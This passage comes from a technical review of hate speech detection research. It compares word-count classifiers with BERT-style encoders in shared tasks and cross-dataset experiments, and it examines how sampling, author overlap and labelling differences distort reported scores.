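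Arango and colleagues take this as support for their view that the spread of authors matters. The improvement is less impressive given that a program that flags every tweet would have an F1 of 0.59 for the hateful class on SemEval. Agrawal and Awekar's method came close to doing that, since its precision and recall imply that it flagged about three quarters of the tweets. Macro-F1, which penalises indiscriminate flagging, rose only from 0.475 to 0.516 and from 0.472 to 0.541. The repair also made it possible for a classifier to do well on the mixture by telling the two sources apart, because all the tweets taken from Davidson's dataset were hateful and all the harmless ones came from Waseem and Hovy.

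Researchers often cannot check for this problem. The organisers of the SemEval competition declined to reveal which tweets shared an author, partly for privacy and partly because they thought hate speech detection should focus on language, not users. Arango and colleagues respond that dataset creators should at least disclose whether a large share of the messages comes from the same people.

### Features or data

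Missing vocabulary is largely a problem with the features. Character n-grams reduce it, as the Yahoo experiments had shown for disguised spellings, and encoders avoid unknown words almost entirely by splitting them into smaller known units. Neither method can determine from the spelling alone whether a new word is an insult, so some of the problem remains until someone collects newer posts.

Classifiers rely on topic words because of the data they are trained on. If nine in ten training tweets about football are sexist, "football" is good evidence of sexism in that collection, and any method can reduce its errors there by using the word. Better features may let a classifier use other evidence as well, but nothing in the data favours that evidence over the topic word. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports that even a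 classifier built on the embeddings of a large language model, a much more advanced representation, still tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people.

The remedies therefore change the data. Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding randomly chosen tweets that contain the suspect words, since few of those will be abusive, but this works only for words that someone has already identified. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) instead uses about 364,000 synthetic posts in which neither the group mentioned nor any particular phrase is correlated with the label. Adding them to the training data improved performance on unfamiliar expressions without lowering it on data like the original training set.

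Author overlap also comes from the data and how researchers split it, and more capable features may make it easier to exploit. Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off*, fine-tuned BERT on the 9,523 Waseem and Hovy tweets they could still download. They then trained a simple classifier to identify which of the ten most prolific authors wrote a tweet, using BERT's internal representation. It was right 88% of the time, compared with 84% before fine-tuning and 53% for always guessing the most frequent author. On Reddit comments spread more evenly across authors, fine-tuning for hate speech did not make authors easier to identify. The increase on Twitter does not prove that BERT had learned anyone's style, because a representation that separates racist tweets from the rest will also pick out the one person who wrote nearly all of them.

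The best evidence that data can matter more than features comes from an experiment in which Wiegand and colleagues kept the features fixed. They trained the same fastText classifier on each of six datasets and tested it on the others, merging all the labels into "abusive" and "not abusive". These are the results for three of the datasets, with in-dataset scores on the diagonal.

| Trained on | Wikipedia comments | Near-random tweets | Waseem and Hovy tweets |
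|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Near-random tweets | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Waseem and Hovy tweets | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

A classifier with one static vector per word performed almost as well when it was trained on a Wikipedia dataset and tested on a Twitter one, or the reverse, as when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. Both datasets began as random samples to which researchers added abusive posts, and in both, about three quarters of the abusive posts contained a word from a list of abusive terms. Such words mean much the same on either site. Only 44% of the abusive tweets in the Waseem and Hovy dataset contained a listed word, and classifiers trained on other datasets also did badly on it, so the poor transfer is partly due to abuse that no word list would catch. That abuse should have made the dataset hard even for classifiers trained on it,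 yet the score within the dataset was 0.81, which Wiegand and colleagues attribute to bias in the sample.

Razo and Kübler questioned how much of this was due to sampling, since the six datasets also came from different websites. They drew both random and topic-based samples from Wikipedia comments and from comments on news sites, and trained a support vector machine on word n-grams. Abuse was harder to detect in the topic-based samples, where F1 was 0.52 on Wikipedia and 0.29 on news sites, compared with 0.66 and 0.34 in the random samples. The two sources differed more than the two sampling methods did. But they tested every classifier on the kind of sample it had trained on, so their experiment does not measure how a classifier trained on one collection's uses of the word "football" handles the word in another.

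## BERT in the shared tasks of 2019 and 2020

In October 2018, researchers at Google published BERT, a neural network trained on large amounts of ordinary English text that anyone could adapt to their own task. Within months, teams were entering it in shared tasks, public competitions in which the organisers release labelled training data but keep the test labels secret, which rules out the kind of leak that produced the F1 of 0.93 in 2017. BERT and its successors won most of these competitions, but their lead over word counts varied greatly between datasets. A support vector machine won one English competition in which the test tweets differed from the training tweets.

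### ELMo, the step before BERT

ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models), published earlier in 2018, already produced contextual embeddings. It uses LSTMs trained to predict the next word when running from left to right and the previous word when running from right to left. This training needs no labels, so it can use any text. A word's embedding combines the states of both directions at that word, so it depends on the whole sentence.

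This is enough to separate the two earlier example sentences, A ("we do not hate them, they are human") and B ("they are not human, we do hate them"). When the left-to-right LSTM reaches "hate", it has processed "we do not" in A and "they are not human, we do" in B, so the vector for "hate" differs. The average of the LSTM's vectors over all eight words generally differs too, whereas the average of static vectors is the same for both sentences.

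An LSTM passes information along one word at a time, so the influence of distant words tends to fade. BERT instead connects each word directly to every other word in the input. Researchers also usually trained BERT together with the classifier, whereas they had usually left ELMo unchanged and trained a separate classifier on its vectors.

### How BERT processes a sentence

BERT first splits a text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word fragments. It keeps common words whole and divides the rest into fragments. "Subhum4n" might become "sub", "hum", "4" and "n". BERT therefore has some vector for any spelling.

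Each token starts with a vector that adds together one vector for the token and another for its position in the text. A series of layers then revises these vectors by self-attention, which mixes information from all the tokens. For a token i with the vector xᵢ, the layer computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying xᵢ by three learned matrices:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, kᵢ = W_K xᵢ, vᵢ = W_V xᵢ

The weight of token j in the new vector for token i depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

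aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d), summed over all tokens m

outputᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over all tokens j

Here d is the length of the query. Dividing by its square root keeps long vectors from producing extreme scores. The weights for each token add up to 1.

Suppose the matrices have come to favour the preceding word. For "hate", let the score inside the exponential be 3 for the preceding word, 1 for "hate" itself and 0 for the other six words. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and six times 1, which add up to 28.8. The preceding word therefore has a weight of 0.70, "hate" has 0.09 and each of the others has 0.03. Suppose also that one number in the value vectors marks negation, with 1 for "not" and 0 for every other word. With the same scores for "human", that number in the output is:

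| Output for | Sentence A | Sentence B |
|---|---|---|
| "hate" | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| "human" | 0.03 | 0.70 |

The layer adds the output to the token's old vector, so the result still identifies the word. A small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. It can compute a number that is high only when a vector combines "hate" with negation, which happens in A but not in B.

This works only because of the position vectors. Without them, every word would have the same query, key and value in both sentences, so its output would also be the same. Self-attention would then be as insensitive to word order as an average of static vectors.

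BERT-base, the smaller version, has 12 layers, each of which performs 12 of these calculations (called heads) in parallel, and its vectors have 768 numbers. BERT-large has 24 layers with 16 heads each, and its vectors have 1,024 numbers (Dowlagar and Mamidi, 2021, *HASOCOne@FIRE-HASOC2020*).

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The matrices start out random and acquire useful values through pretraining. BERT's developers used English Wikipedia and a large collection of books. Their program selected 15% of the tokens, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. In "we do not ___ them, they are human", the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts all the weights to reduce

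loss = −ln P(hidden token)

If the probability of "hate" rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.69. BERT also learned to predict whether one sentence followed another in the original text.

RoBERTa, Facebook's 2019 version of BERT, has nearly the same architecture but was pretrained differently. Wiedemann, Yimam and Biemann (2020), in *UHH-LT at SemEval-2020 Task 12*, list the changes: longer training on more and cleaner text, larger batches, longer sequences, hidden words that vary during training, and no sentence-pair task.

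Fine-tuning turns the pretrained encoder into a classifier. BERT places an artificial token at the start of every text, and its final vector h serves as a summary. A new layer converts h into class probabilities:

P = softmax(W h + b)

With two classes, this is equivalent to the logistic regression of the older systems, applied to 768 numbers that the encoder computes. The layer adds 2 × 768 weights and two biases, or 1,538 numbers. But training on the labelled posts also changes the encoder's roughly 110 million weights, so the features adapt to the task. Dowlagar and Mamidi did this training on a single graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

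### OffensEval 2019

The first large test of BERT in this field was OffensEval, part of the yearly SemEval series of language-processing competitions. The main task in OffensEval was to separate offensive tweets from all others. Any swearing counted as offensive, so the scores do not measure how well the systems detected hate speech. The training set had 13,240 tweets and the test set had 860, of which 240 were offensive.

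The winner among 104 teams fine-tuned BERT-base with mostly default settings, making only two passes through the training data. *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) reports that seven of the top ten teams used BERT. The table combines figures from that paper with those in *Duluth at SemEval-2019 Task 6* by Pedersen (2020), who entered simpler systems.

| Method | Macro-F1 |
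|---|---|
| Always "not offensive" | 0.42 |
| TF-IDF on single words, logistic regression | 0.68 |
| Organisers' support vector machine | 0.69 |
| List of 563 words | 0.73 |
| Organisers' bidirectional LSTM | 0.75 |
| Organisers' convolutional network | 0.80 |
| Best system without BERT | 0.81 |
| BERT-base (winner) | 0.83 |

BERT's macro-F1 lead over TF-IDF is large, at 0.15, but part of it comes from an unfavourable threshold. Pedersen's TF-IDF logistic regression flagged only 91 tweets, 80 of them offensive, and missed two thirds of the offensive tweets. The word list flagged 190, 128 of them offensive. Both methods were 80% accurate, but the list had the higher macro-F1 because its recall was much better for offensive tweets, the smaller class. A lower threshold might have brought logistic regression closer to the list, which was 0.10 behind BERT.

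The convolutional network was only 0.03 behind. With 240 offensive tweets in the test, a gap of that size could be partly chance.

In 2019, a hand-written keyword filter won the second task, separating targeted insults from general swearing, with a score of 0.755. The team that had won the main task with BERT came fourth with 0.716. The third task, which was closer to hate speech classification, was to identify whether an insult was aimed at an individual, a group or something else. A BERT system won this task with 0.66, well above the organisers' support vector machine (0.45) but still far from reliable.

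Some of the remaining errors may be errors in the labels. Pedersen found "Ouch!" and "Dont believe the hype" among the training tweets labelled offensive, and several tweets with strong swearing among those labelled harmless.

### HatEval: when the test tweets changed

HatEval, the SemEval competition whose tweets Arango and colleagues used for their cross-dataset test, did concern hate speech. Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019) report in *SemEval-2019 Task 5* that the English results were very different from OffensEval's.

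The winning team scored a macro-F1 of 0.651 with a support vector machine trained only on the competition's tweets. The classifier used vectors from Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, a pretrained network that turns a whole sentence into one vector. A network built on a model similar to BERT, pretrained on 50 million tweets, came fourth with 0.535. The organisers' TF-IDF baseline scored 0.451, and always answering "not hateful" scored 0.367. About half of the 69 submissions did no better than the TF-IDF baseline.

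HatEval is therefore a counterexample to the claim that fine-tuned BERT is superior, but its winner also relied on a pretrained network, so the result doesn't count against pretraining. It does contradict a remark by Wiedemann and colleagues that practically all winners of several competitions, including HatEval, had fine-tuned a transformer (the family of networks BERT belongs to).

Systems that had looked good during development did badly on the English test:

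| System | Macro-F1 in development | Macro-F1 on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Word n-grams | 0.715 | 0.480 |
| Averaged fastText vectors | 0.601 | 0.569 |
| Word and character n-grams with fastText vectors | about 0.78 | 0.475 |

All three rows show results from a support vector machine. The first two come from Perelló, Tomás and colleagues (2019), in *UA at SemEval-2019 Task 5*, and the third from Zhang, Wojatzki and colleagues (2019), in *ltl.uni-due at SemEval-2019 Task 5*. *CiTIUS-COLE at SemEval-2019 Task 5* describes another system, which combined TF-IDF with word vectors. Its F1 fell from about 81% on the training data to 36% on the test data. The n-gram classifier of Perelló and colleagues was right 50% of the time on the test data, whereas labelling everything "not hateful" would have been right 58% of the time.

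Perelló and colleagues suggest that missing vocabulary was one reason. The training tweets contained 65% of the development set's vocabulary but only 55% of the test set's. Missing words affect word vectors less.

Zhang and colleagues found a more specific cause. The word "bitch" occurred in 12% of the training tweets, and 78% of those were hateful. It occurred in 38% of the test tweets, but only 44% of those were hateful. A classifier that flagged every test tweet with this word would wrongly flag about 640, more than a third of all the harmless test tweets. This explanation fits the errors better than missing vocabulary does. Basile and colleagues examined the 569 test tweets that all three top systems got wrong, and 89% were false alarms. One of these false alarms was an affectionate tweet about the writer's mother, who had jokingly used the word for herself.

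The shift probably came from how the organisers assembled the data. They took most of the training tweets about women from two earlier competitions on misogyny and collected most of the other tweets between July and September 2018. For half of the task, the English test was therefore close to a cross-dataset test.

Encoders did not clearly handle this shift better. The averaged static vectors of Perelló and colleagues would have taken third place, ahead of the BERT-like system. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT, but it scored 0.660 in cross-validation on the training tweets, below a support vector machine on single words (0.693). They did not submit it, so it has no test score. A multilingual model was probably a poor choice for English tweets.

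In Spanish, where scores changed less between the development and test sets, the best systems were nearly tied. Two support vector machines, both using n-grams among other features, led with 0.730, and a BERT model adapted to Twitter scored 0.729. The TF-IDF baseline was close behind at 0.701.

### TF-IDF, ELMo and BERT on the same posts

Competition rankings compare whole systems from teams that differ in skill, preprocessing and extra data. A team led by Ranasinghe made a cleaner comparison, between its own models, in the 2019 edition of HASOC, a series of competitions on hate speech and offensive content in English, German and Hindi. Fine-tuned BERT outperformed the team's recurrent networks in all three languages, according to *Hate speech detection using static BERT embeddings* (Rajput, Punn and colleagues, 2021). The recurrent networks used fastText vectors, so the result does not measure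 BERT's lead over n-grams.

For the 2020 edition, Dowlagar and Mamidi compared three methods of separating hateful, offensive or profane posts from the rest. Two used a support vector machine, with either TF-IDF values of subword tokens or the average of a post's ELMo vectors as input. The third was fine-tuned BERT, in a multilingual version for German and Hindi.

| Macro-F1 | TF-IDF | ELMo | BERT |
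|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.816 | 0.824 | 0.883 |
| German | 0.733 | 0.717 | 0.779 |
| Hindi | 0.597 | 0.609 | 0.635 |

In English, BERT classified 719 of the 814 test posts correctly, compared with 682 for ELMo and 664 for TF-IDF. ELMo had little or no advantage over TF-IDF in macro-F1, although its vector for a word depends on the sentence. Only the English results are a fair test of ELMo, since the researchers seem to have used an English ELMo model for all three languages.

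The gain was less useful for identifying hate speech itself. When the classifiers had to tell hateful, offensive and profane posts apart, BERT's macro-F1 in English was 0.54, compared with 0.47 for TF-IDF. BERT recognised profane and harmless posts but labelled most hateful and offensive posts as merely profane. It had similar difficulty with Davidson's tweets.

### OffensEval 2020: a higher score on an easier test

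The best macro-F1 in English at OffensEval rose from 0.83 in 2019 to 0.92 in 2020. The top ten teams in 2020 all used BERT, RoBERTa or closely related models. Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues (2020) suggest in *SemEval-2020 Task 12* that the new training set of more than nine million tweets helped. Four kinds of model, trained on the 2019 data, had labelled those tweets automatically.

The winning team, Wiedemann and colleagues, did not use the new labels. They continued RoBERTa-large's masked-word training on 436,123 of the new tweets, then fine-tuned it on the labelled tweets from 2019. (The organisers' overview describes the winning entry as a group of ALBERT models, another variant of BERT, but the team tested that combination only after the competition.) The extra pretraining raised the average score over ten runs from 0.919 to 0.921. BERT-base, fine-tuned on the 2019 training tweets without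 this step, scored 0.910 on the new test. The same kind of model with the same training data had won the 2019 competition with 0.829, so most of the increase in scores since 2019 must come from an easier test.

The test was easier because of how the organisers built it. They used the labelling models, including BERT, to select tweets that were probably offensive, which people then checked. They also added 2,500 tweets that the models had labelled harmless, which nobody checked. The test contained 1,080 offensive and 2,807 harmless tweets, so people must have judged 307 of the selected tweets harmless.

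A program that repeated the models' selection would find all 1,080 offensive tweets and raise 307 false alarms. Its F1 would be 0.876 for the offensive class and 0.942 for the harmless class, giving a macro-F1 of 0.909, the same as the median team's. BERT-base performed similarly, with 98% recall on the offensive tweets and about 275 false alarms. A score near 0.91 on this test may therefore reflect little more than agreement with the models that selected the tweets.

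There is no good n-gram baseline for English in 2020. Logistic regression on words and word pairs scored 0.771 in Pedersen (2020), *Duluth at SemEval-2020 Task 12*, but Pedersen had counted a training tweet as offensive only if the labelling models gave it a score above 0.8. Only 4% of the training tweets counted as offensive, compared with 28% of the test tweets. The classifier had a precision of 0.90 but missed half of the offensive test tweets. The gap of 0.15 to the winner therefore reflects the cutoff as much as the use of n-grams.

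Pedersen also inspected ten random samples of ten missed tweets. In each sample, he doubted the "offensive" label of two to five tweets, often because the tweet only contained a swear word or a slur used within a group. He suspected that the top systems had learned these labeling quirks.

BERT-type models also won in the other four languages, Arabic, Danish, Greek and Turkish. In Danish, a system without a neural network came sixth of 38, scoring 0.774 against the winner's 0.812. The Danish test set had only 41 offensive comments, too few to say with confidence which system was better.

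### How the gap varies between datasets

Nge, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, tested five pretrained models against Delta TF-IDF, a variant of TF-IDF that gives more weight to words distributed unevenly between hateful and harmless training posts. DistilBERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa (a later relative of RoBERTa) are encoders, while Gemma-7B and gpt-oss-20b are much larger generative models.

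Their tables give two figures for each result. The figure outside the brackets is the score after standard training, and the one inside is the score after an added technique, such as creating altered copies of posts. These are the macro-F1 scores after standard training:

| Dataset | Delta TF-IDF | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Gemma-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab and Reddit comments | 0.874 | 0.900 | 0.902 | 0.903 | 0.842 | 0.912 |
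| Stormfront forum | 0.558 | 0.772 | 0.811 | 0.802 | 0.733 | 0.815 |
| Tweets from extremist groups | 0.412 | 0.444 | 0.480 | 0.487 | 0.490 | 0.483 |
| Merged data | 0.777 | 0.836 | 0.856 | 0.857 | 0.804 | 0.863 |

RoBERTa outscored Delta TF-IDF by 0.03 on the Gab and Reddit comments and by 0.25 on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Nge and colleagues write that the pretrained models consistently outperformed Delta TF-IDF, but Gemma-7B scored below it on Gab and Reddit.

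Class balance probably explains much of the difference between those two datasets. About 36% of the Gab and Reddit comments are hateful, compared with 11% of the Stormfront sentences. Delta TF-IDF was 89.7% accurate on Stormfront, where always answering "not hateful" would be 89.1% accurate, so it must have flagged few of the hateful sentences. It still ranked sentences almost as well as RoBERTa, with an AUC of 0.82 against 0.85, so a lower threshold might have closed part of the gap, as with logistic regression in OffensEval. But when Nge and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by oversampling and reweighting, Delta TF-IDF's Stormfront scores did not change.

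The results on tweets from extremist groups, whose hate is mostly implicit, are of little use for comparing the methods. About 24% of the tweets are hateful, so always answering "not hateful" would be 76% accurate, and no model did better than that after standard training. Delta TF-IDF had an AUC of 0.31, which means it usually ranked hateful tweets below non-hateful ones. Brook and Markov's encoder reached a macro-F1 of 0.72 on similar tweets, so a fault in the data or the procedure seems more likely than an inability to learn.

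In the study, Delta TF-IDF reached an accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.982 on Stormfront when altered copies of posts were added. These two figures cannot both come from data in which 11% of the sentences are hateful, because at that accuracy the F1 for the hateful class could be at most about 0.92, and macro-F1 at most about 0.96. The researchers therefore seem to have scored the classifier on artificially balanced data. They used cross-validation for Delta TF-IDF, so altered copies of the same sentence may also have been in both the training and the test parts, much like the copied tweets in Agrawal and Awekar's system. The result is not evidence that word counts can match encoders on real posts.

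### Pretraining, size and context

BERT has far more weights than a TF-IDF classifier, has already learned from other text, and uses vectors that depend on context. The experiments only partly separate the effects of these differences.

Model size seems to matter least. On the 2020 OffensEval test, Wiedemann and colleagues measured 0.910 for BERT-base and 0.916 for BERT-large, which has twice as many layers. RoBERTa-base, which has as many layers as BERT-base but better pretraining, scored 0.917, and RoBERTa-large scored 0.920. Better pretraining helped at least as much as doubling the layers, although all these differences are small and the test was poor. In the 2026 comparison, gpt-oss-20b has about 160 times as many parameters as RoBERTa, yet its macro-F1 was never more than 0.01 higher. DistilBERT beat the far larger Gemma-7B on three of the four datasets.

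Context alone does not explain BERT's lead. The bidirectional LSTM in OffensEval 2019 took word order into account but scored 0.08 lower than BERT. ELMo's vectors were both pretrained and contextual, yet they barely improved on TF-IDF in HASOC. Averaging them may have discarded useful information, and Dowlagar and Mamidi did not fine-tune ELMo as they did BERT. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of BERT's architecture and pretraining.

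Rajput and colleagues came closest to isolating what pretraining contributes. They ran BERT on 998 YouTube and Reddit comments and averaged each word's contextual vectors into one static vector. They then used these vectors in networks that other researchers had tested on the same comments with GloVe and fastText vectors. F1 rose from 0.769 to 0.797 for a bidirectional LSTM and from 0.729 to 0.791 for a one-directional LSTM. Fine-tuned BERT scored 0.788.

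After averaging, each word had the same vector in every sentence, so the improvement came from what BERT had learned about individual words in pretraining. The LSTMs still took word order into account, and the GloVe and fastText vectors were also pretrained, so the experiment compares two kinds of pretraining. On a dataset this small, the LSTMs' lead over fine-tuned BERT is too small to be strong evidence that they are better.

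## Four models across nine datasets: what encoders gain when the test data change

Most of the competitions that BERT won used training and test posts from the same collection. To find out how much of BERT's lead survives a change of dataset, researchers have to train an encoder and a word-based model on one team's posts and test both on another team's. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) ran an unusually large comparison of this kind, with four models and nine datasets. Encoders usually did best on unfamiliar data as well. In a later study that tested an encoder and a support vector machine side by side, both lost about the same amount of performance on unfamiliar data, so the encoder's lead hardly changed.

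### 1,698 classifiers

The four models were BERT, ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT that reuses one set of weights in all its layers), fastText and a support vector machine. The nine datasets were public, widely used and in English, but their labels did not match. Fortuna and colleagues therefore standardised the categories, for example by merging one dataset's "sexism" with another's "misogyny". They then trained 450 yes-or-no classifiers with each of BERT, ALBERT and fastText, and 348 with the support vector machine. They tested the models both on the dataset they were trained on and on other datasets.

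According to Yin and Zubiaga, BERT and ALBERT tended to transfer best between datasets, but fastText beat BERT on some combinations. Classifiers trained on broad categories such as "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" transferred better than those trained on "hate speech". This is plausible because swearing and insults use much the same words across datasets, while dataset builders disagree about what makes an insult hateful.

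To find out what predicts transfer, Fortuna and colleagues trained a random forest to predict each classifier's score from properties of the models and datasets. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. A classifier had to do well on its own dataset to do well on another. The training and target categories mattered just as much, as did the share of the new dataset's vocabulary that was missing from the training data. The size of the training set mattered little, and the researchers could not confirm that the share of abusive posts had any effect.

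The first of these findings favours encoders, since they have the best in-dataset scores. But a high in-dataset score is necessary but not sufficient for generalising to new data, because a classifier can also get one by recognising search terms or authors. Yin and Zubiaga cite a 2018 network with convolutional and recurrent layers that beat earlier models on six datasets, then lost more than 30 points of macro-F1 on new ones, a bigger drop than a plain LSTM's. The findings about datasets from the random forest are also less certain than the number of classifiers suggests. All 1,698 come from the same nine datasets, so a property such as size takes only a few different values.

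*Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets* (2023) attributes the encoders' advantage to the large amount of text used in pretraining. But pretraining alone does not seem to be enough. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, a linear classifier trained on the output of NV-Embed, a large embedding model whose weights were left unchanged, scored less than 2 points lower than a fine-tuned NV-Embed within a dataset, but up to 7 points lower across datasets.

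### How far BERT falls

In *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019) used four sets of English tweets: Waseem and Hovy's, Davidson's, Founta and colleagues' collection of about 100,000, and OLID, the dataset behind OffensEval 2019.

The first experiment compared four models within each of four datasets, using the original labels. BERT had the highest macro-F1 on all four, but it beat a support vector machine with TF-IDF values by only 0.014 to 0.067. ELMo did worse than the support vector machine on two of the datasets. On the Waseem and Hovy tweets, even BERT scored only 0.58, probably because Twitter had removed so many of them. Only 17 racist tweets were left, so a third of the macro-F1 depended on about three tweets in the test set.

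For the cross-dataset test, Swamy and colleagues reduced all the labels to "abusive" and "not abusive" and used only BERT. The table shows macro-F1, with in-dataset scores on the diagonal.

| Trained on | Waseem and Hovy | Davidson | Founta | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
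| OLID | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The average is 0.88 within datasets and 0.70 across them. The largest drop, 0.35, is for the classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and tested on Davidson's. Later papers usually quote a range of 2 to 30 points, which understates the largest drop.

The classifier trained on OLID did better on Founta's tweets than on OLID's own test tweets. Founta's are easier, since three of the four classifiers scored above 0.9 on them. A drop in score from one dataset to another therefore reflects both how poorly the classifier transfers and how hard the new test is.

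On the Waseem and Hovy tweets, a program that labels every tweet "not abusive" is right 74% of the time. BERT was right 73% of the time after training on Founta's tweets and 71% after training on OLID. Swamy and colleagues searched OLID's 14,100 tweets for terms from Hatebase and found 55 matches for sexist terms and 567 for racist ones. Most of OLID seems to be about politics. A classifier trained on it had little chance to learn about sexism, and it labelled 57% of Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets as not offensive.

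The researchers concluded, mainly from the results for Davidson's dataset, that datasets with a larger share of abusive posts transfer better. In Davidson's dataset, 83% of the tweets are hateful or offensive. Wiegand and colleagues had found the opposite with fastText, which performed best when trained on the datasets with the fewest abusive posts. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of the share of abuse from the effects of everything else that makes Davidson's tweets unusual.

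*Improving Cross-Domain Hate Speech Generalizability with Emotion Knowledge* (2023) reports similar losses for BERT. For a dataset of offensive Reddit posts, F1 was 0.93 within the dataset and averaged 0.62 across datasets. Adding training data about emotions raised F1 by an average of 2.1% to 8.5%, depending on the training set, and so recovered only a small part of such a loss.

### Does the encoder keep its lead?

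Swamy and colleagues tested only BERT across datasets, so their results do not show whether a simpler model's performance would have dropped more. Wiegand and colleagues had already tested fastText on two of the same datasets, including Founta's, which supplied the near-random tweets in their experiment.

| Training and test data | fastText (Wiegand and colleagues) | BERT (Swamy and colleagues) |
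|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, both | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Waseem and Hovy, then Founta | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Founta, both | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Founta, then Waseem and Hovy | 0.65 | 0.60 |

BERT led by 0.06 or 0.07 when trained and tested on the same dataset, but was slightly behind when tested on a different one, so a lead of this size can easily disappear. The scores don't establish that BERT transfers worse, because the two teams prepared the data differently. Swamy and colleagues had lost nearly all the racist tweets, which may have made their version harder to transfer to and from.

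A comparison within a single study is more reliable. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) compared four encoders with a support vector machine on English tweets from 13 datasets. The encoders were BERT, RoBERTa and two models pretrained on tweets, BERTweet and TimeLMs. BERTweet was trained from scratch, while TimeLMs continued RoBERTa's training. Measuring Hate Speech was the best single training set for both BERTweet and the support vector machine, so their scores can be compared directly on its own test tweets and on those of 11 other datasets.

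| Macro-F1 after training on Measuring Hate Speech | Flagging nothing | Support vector machine | BERTweet | BERTweet's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.402 | 0.800 | 0.893 | 0.093 |
| Average of 11 other datasets | 0.374 | 0.468 | 0.555 | 0.087 |

When the dataset changed, BERTweet's score fell by 0.338 and the support vector machine's by 0.332, so the encoder was no more resistant to the change in this experiment. BERTweet still scored higher both before and after the change, and it beat the support vector machine on all 11 datasets, by between 0.02 and 0.19.

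The same 0.09 lead for BERTweet matters more on the unfamiliar datasets, where the support vector machine did little better than a program that flags nothing. The support vector machine's margin over that program shrank from 0.40 to 0.09, and BERTweet's from 0.49 to 0.18. BERTweet was still useful on some datasets where the support vector machine was close to useless, but on others neither was any good. The extreme case is the dataset of tweets about prejudice against East Asian people during the pandemic. Nearly all of these tweets are hateful, and BERTweet's macro-F1 of 0.13 implies that it found fewer than one in six of the hateful ones.

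This result comes from one training set and one encoder, BERTweet, which had the advantage of pretraining on tweets. Still, it fits the other evidence. Fortuna and colleagues found that encoders usually transferred best, with exceptions, and Yin and Zubiaga mention two other studies in which a support vector machine sometimes beat BERT on a new dataset. Yin and Zubiaga thought BERT's drops in performance were "seemingly smaller" than those of earlier networks, but they were comparing studies that used different datasets.

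### One post with two correct labels

Part of every cross-dataset loss comes from differences in labeling. Waseem and Hovy's criteria count any sexist slur, so the earlier example of offensive language, "Stop acting like a bitch and grow up already", is sexist under their rules, and later studies convert "sexist" to "hate speech". Davidson's coders tended to label such insults as merely offensive. If the task is to separate hate speech from everything else, the same post counts as hate speech in one dataset but not in the other.

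When two datasets label the same sentence differently, a better representation cannot make a classifier correct on both. An encoder can distinguish two sentences that have the same bag-of-words representation, but it computes the same vector x for the same sentence in either dataset. The classifier therefore gives the same answer f(x) for both, and that answer must be wrong in one of them.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 posts, of which 200 are hateful under its own rules. The training dataset's rules would also count another 100 posts that contain sexist insults. A classifier that has learned the training rules perfectly flags 300 posts, and 200 of those count as correct:

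precision = 200/300 = 0.67, recall = 200/200 = 1, F1 = 0.80

The classifier's macro-F1 is 0.87, although all its predictions are correct under the rules it was given. A stronger encoder might learn those rules from fewer examples, but it would still score 0.87.

What can help is information from outside the post. Researchers can relabel the data, add training examples from the new dataset, or tell the model which definition applies. (Some generative models accept a written definition along with the post.)

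Studies that combine datasets make their own decisions about labels, and these can differ as much as the original ones. Swamy and colleagues counted every offensive tweet in OLID as abusive, which is 33% of the dataset. Antypas and Camacho-Collados wanted only hate speech, so they counted an offensive tweet as hateful only if it targeted a group, which is 8% of the OLID tweets they kept. An insult to one person is therefore a positive example in the first study and a negative one in the second, so their OLID scores measure different things.

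Datasets can also use the same label to mean different things. Yin and Zubiaga describe a study that compared classes by averaging the word vectors of the posts in each one. Davidson's "hate speech" class was fairly close to HatEval's but very different from Waseem and Hovy's racism and sexism classes.

A model's score can differ widely between two datasets on a similar topic. In Antypas and Camacho-Collados's experiments, BERTweet scored 0.87 on a dataset about sexism, partly collected by searching for the phrase "call me sexist, but". It scored 0.52 on an extension of the Waseem and Hovy data, which also consists largely of tweets about women. The published scores do not show how much of this drop comes from the labels and how much from the search phrase.

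### Thirteen datasets in one

One remedy for a dataset's narrow coverage is to train on many datasets. Antypas and Camacho-Collados combined 13, removed duplicates and unified the labels, which left 83,230 tweets, a third of them hateful. They fine-tuned each model on the combined training data and tested it separately on 12 of the datasets. The other dataset, MLMA, had no class of harmless tweets under their rules, so they used it only as part of the combined data.

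More data usually helps, whatever its source, so the experiment also included a sample of the combined data that was only as large as each model's best single training set. This separates the effect of variety from that of quantity. The table gives the average macro-F1 over the 12 test sets.

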